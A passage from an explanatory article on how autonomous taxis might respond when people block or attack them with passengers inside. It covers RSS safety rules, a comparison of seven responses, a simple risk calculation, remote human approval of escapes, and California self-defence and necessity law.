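Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the one in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to *a* during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or more. *B* is the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. For a stationary obstacle, *u* is 0, and a car travelling at 30 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres.

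If a man steps into the road 20 metres ahead and stays there, the car can therefore stop in time. He breaks none of the assumptions by standing still, so the car must wait until he moves. The cyclists in Golden Gate Park could also have stayed within the bounds while slowing the car to a crawl. RSS is designed to keep a car from causing collisions, but it does not guarantee that the car will make progress.

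RSS also has no way to represent an assault. Watson's car was stationary and could not run into the man breaking its window, so under RSS it was behaving safely for the whole ten minutes. One RSS rule requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but that rule did not apply because no crash was imminent.

RSS does, however, let the car escape by reversing or steering around a person if it can keep a safe distance from everyone in its new path. Engineers could therefore add a rule for leaving dangerous situations without relaxing the rules on collisions. That rule would be hard to apply when the attacker is within arm's reach, because the car must allow for him stepping sideways as it pulls away.

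A later standard, IEEE 2846, covers the assumptions developers make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. After the attacks in San Francisco, an operator can hardly treat deliberate blocking as unforeseeable.

### Seven ways to respond

The table compares the main dangers of each response. The last column covers people the vehicle mistakes for attackers, such as a passer-by who knocks on the window to report a flat tyre.

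| Response | Danger to the passenger | Danger to the person outside | Danger to a misread bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait with the doors locked | Attacker breaks in | Almost none | Almost none |
| Warn with horn or speaker | Attacker gets angrier | Fright | Fright or embarrassment |
| Reverse or take another route | Attacker follows | Small if the path is clear | Small, but the car may leave someone who needs help |
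| Creep forward | Attacker climbs on or retaliates | Fall or crushed foot | The same injuries |
| Call the police | Help comes too late | Arrest, perhaps with force | Wrongful arrest |
| Record | No immediate protection | Later prosecution | Suspicion and loss of privacy |
| Let a human authorise escape | Slow or wrong decision | Injury if the human misjudges the gap | Injury if the human misjudges the person |

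Waiting is safest for everyone outside the car, so it is a reasonable default while nobody is trying to get in. It becomes more dangerous as a crowd grows. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and burned it by setting off fireworks inside (Fortune, 2024). A car with passengers would have needed to leave before the crowd surrounded it.

Getting out is not a reliable alternative to waiting. Gazetteer SF describes a video in which men jumped on and off a stopped Waymo. The person who filmed it said the female passengers got out and were then locked out.

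Reversing would often be the best way to escape if the road behind is clear. Suppose that *h* is the probability that the man outside is hostile, *b* the probability that a hostile man will seriously injure the passenger if the car stays, and *k* the probability that moving will seriously injure someone outside. If all serious injuries count equally, the car should move when

*hb* > *k*.

While the windows are intact, *b* might be 0.05. If reversing along an empty road has a *k* of 0.001, the car should reverse whenever *h* is above 0.02. If pushing forward past the man has a *k* of 0.1, the car should not do so even if he is certainly hostile. Once he has broken a window, *b* might rise to 0.5, and pushing past him would then be the better choice if *h* is above 0.2. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a car should use a safe way out early, even on weak evidence, so that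 it doesn't have to consider a dangerous one later.

A rule that counts all injuries equally is in one respect too generous to an attacker, who chose to create the danger, and it is also too harsh on a bystander. A man who breaks the window of a smoke-filled car to rescue an unconscious passenger looks much like an attacker. If the passenger is awake, the car should use her account of what is happening, because it is the best evidence available.

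Cars that reverse readily would also be easy to manipulate. A prankster could walk towards one and make it back down the street, perhaps towards a friend. Letting the car reverse only once before taking a different route would reduce this problem. In traffic, a car may have no room to reverse. One passenger told The Washington Post that her Waymo stopped at about 2 a.m. behind two drivers who were shouting and throwing things at each other. It waited for the road to clear, whereas a human driver might have taken another road.

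Changing the route also helps when the threat is moving. In November 2024 a car full of young men followed a Waymo carrying a woman named Stephanie and her sister, honking and shouting. Stephanie did not want to lead the men to her home but didn't know how to change the car's route. A 911 dispatcher said the police could not send a patrol car to a moving vehicle. The men gave up when the Waymo was a minute from her house.

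Waymo says its staff cannot change a car's route, but Stephanie could have changed her destination to a police station or a busy hotel if she had known how. A button labelled "someone is following me" could do this for her and tell the police where the car was going. It would endanger nobody outside the car, even if she had misread the situation.

Calling the police is always sensible in a serious attack, but they may not come in time. They reached Fulop only after his attacker had moved away. Recording helps afterwards if somebody uses the footage. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over attacks on Waymos in 2025, including one in which he allegedly stamped on the windscreen of an occupied car until it caved in. But Waymo refused to give its footage to Watson or to Stephanie, who had hoped it would show her pursuers' number plate. In Watson's case, the police recorded the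 attack only as "malicious mischief" and, according to Barmann, could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

Waymo has good reason to be careful about giving riders video, since it may show bystanders and a rider could use it to track someone down. Waymo could avoid these risks by keeping the footage of any reported threat and offering it directly to the police. The passenger should not have to depend on whether the company is willing to prosecute over damage to its windscreen.

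### Letting a human authorise the escape

Philip Koopman doubts that call-centre staff should drive cars away from danger. He told Gazetteer SF that someone new to the situation would probably need longer to understand it than the rider has. He thinks a small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might be better, although the industry has not settled who would be responsible for their decisions.

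His point about time is strongest for sudden threats. In October 2024 a man knocked on the window of a Waymo at a red light, briefly showed a knife and walked away. Waymo says its support staff typically answer calls within 60 seconds, but the rider, Elliot, had no time even to call. But Fulop was under attack for six minutes and Watson for ten, and both asked staff to move the car. In those cases the obstacle was the company's policy or the tools it had given its staff.

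Waymo's repositioning tool would not have been enough, because an attacker could easily keep up with a car moving at 2 mph. Driving the car remotely at higher speeds is harder to do safely because the images reach the specialist late. It might be safer for the specialist to decide that the passenger is in danger and then let the car find its own way out. She could allow it to reverse, make a multi-point turn or leave through a smaller gap than usual, while it kept checking for people in its path.

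Fulop's attacker moved back and forth between windows, so he may at times have been beside the car with the road ahead clear. A car with a specialist's approval could perhaps have pulled away slowly at one of those moments. It could still have crushed his foot, so the specialist would have had to judge whether that risk was smaller than the danger of staying.

The specialist could also make the mistake that automation was meant to avoid. If she hears only from a frightened passenger, she might believe that a beggar is an attacker. She should therefore check the camera images before approving any movement close to a person, though she would need much less evidence to approve a route away from everyone. An attacker inside the car could also ask for help escaping, for example from the police.

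### Self-defence and necessity

A taxi driver in Fulop's position could have claimed self-defence. In California a person may use reasonable force if he reasonably believes that he or someone else is in imminent danger of bodily injury and that force is immediately necessary. He does not have to retreat first, but a jury might still find it unreasonable to drive at a man when the road behind the taxi was clear.

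Software does not hold beliefs in the sense that this test requires, and the engineers who wrote it knew nothing about the man at the window. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether the standards for human self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine. *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a case about a much simpler machine, suggests that a company should be cautious. A man had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door, and it wounded a teenage boy. The California Supreme Court upheld his conviction for assault. It rejected his argument that the shooting was lawful because he could legally have fired the gun himself if he had been there, partly because such a device cannot use discretion and might injure a child, firefighter or police officer.

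Unlike the pistol, a taxi has sensors, would be moving to escape rather than to injure anyone, and carries the people it protects, so a court might treat it more leniently. But the worry about indiscriminate force still applies, because the taxi could mistake a bystander for a threat. No operator should assume that programming a taxi to drive at people would be lawful.

A remote specialist is in a stronger legal position than the software. She can see the scene, form a belief about the danger and act to defend someone else, which the law allows. If her belief was reasonable and the force proportionate, she would have a defence, and the company could rely on that defence if prosecutors tried to hold the company responsible for her act. This is another reason to put a human in charge of any escape that might involve contact. The injured person could still sue the company, for example for designing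 a car that was too easy to trap.

The defence of necessity covers a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. In California, a defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm, with no adequate legal alternative, and must not have created a greater danger than the one avoided. The defendant must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary and not have substantially contributed to the emergency. Prosecutors could argue that an operator fails the last condition because it helped cause the emergency by sending out cars that anyone can stop and giving passengers no way to leave. They could also argue that waiting behind locked doors was an adequate alternative, at least until someone broke a window.

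An operator needs these defences much less if the car breaks only a traffic rule to escape. California's exceptions for emergencies and occupants' safety might have let Elliot's car lawfully cross on red when the man with the knife appeared, if the junction was clear. Koopman told The Washington Post that passengers cannot order a car to break the rules of the road, such as by driving at a person in self-defence. His example involves force against someone as well as a traffic violation, but an operator could let a car break a traffic rule in an emergency and still forbid it to use force.

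The Autopian argues that society should set the rules for such cases, because companies focus on profits. Legislators could start with escapes that involve no contact, by allowing an occupied vehicle under attack to cross a red light, reverse or briefly use a cycle lane if its sensors show that the way is clear. They could then decide whether a trained human may approve a movement that risks injuring someone, and what evidence the human must have that this person is an attacker.
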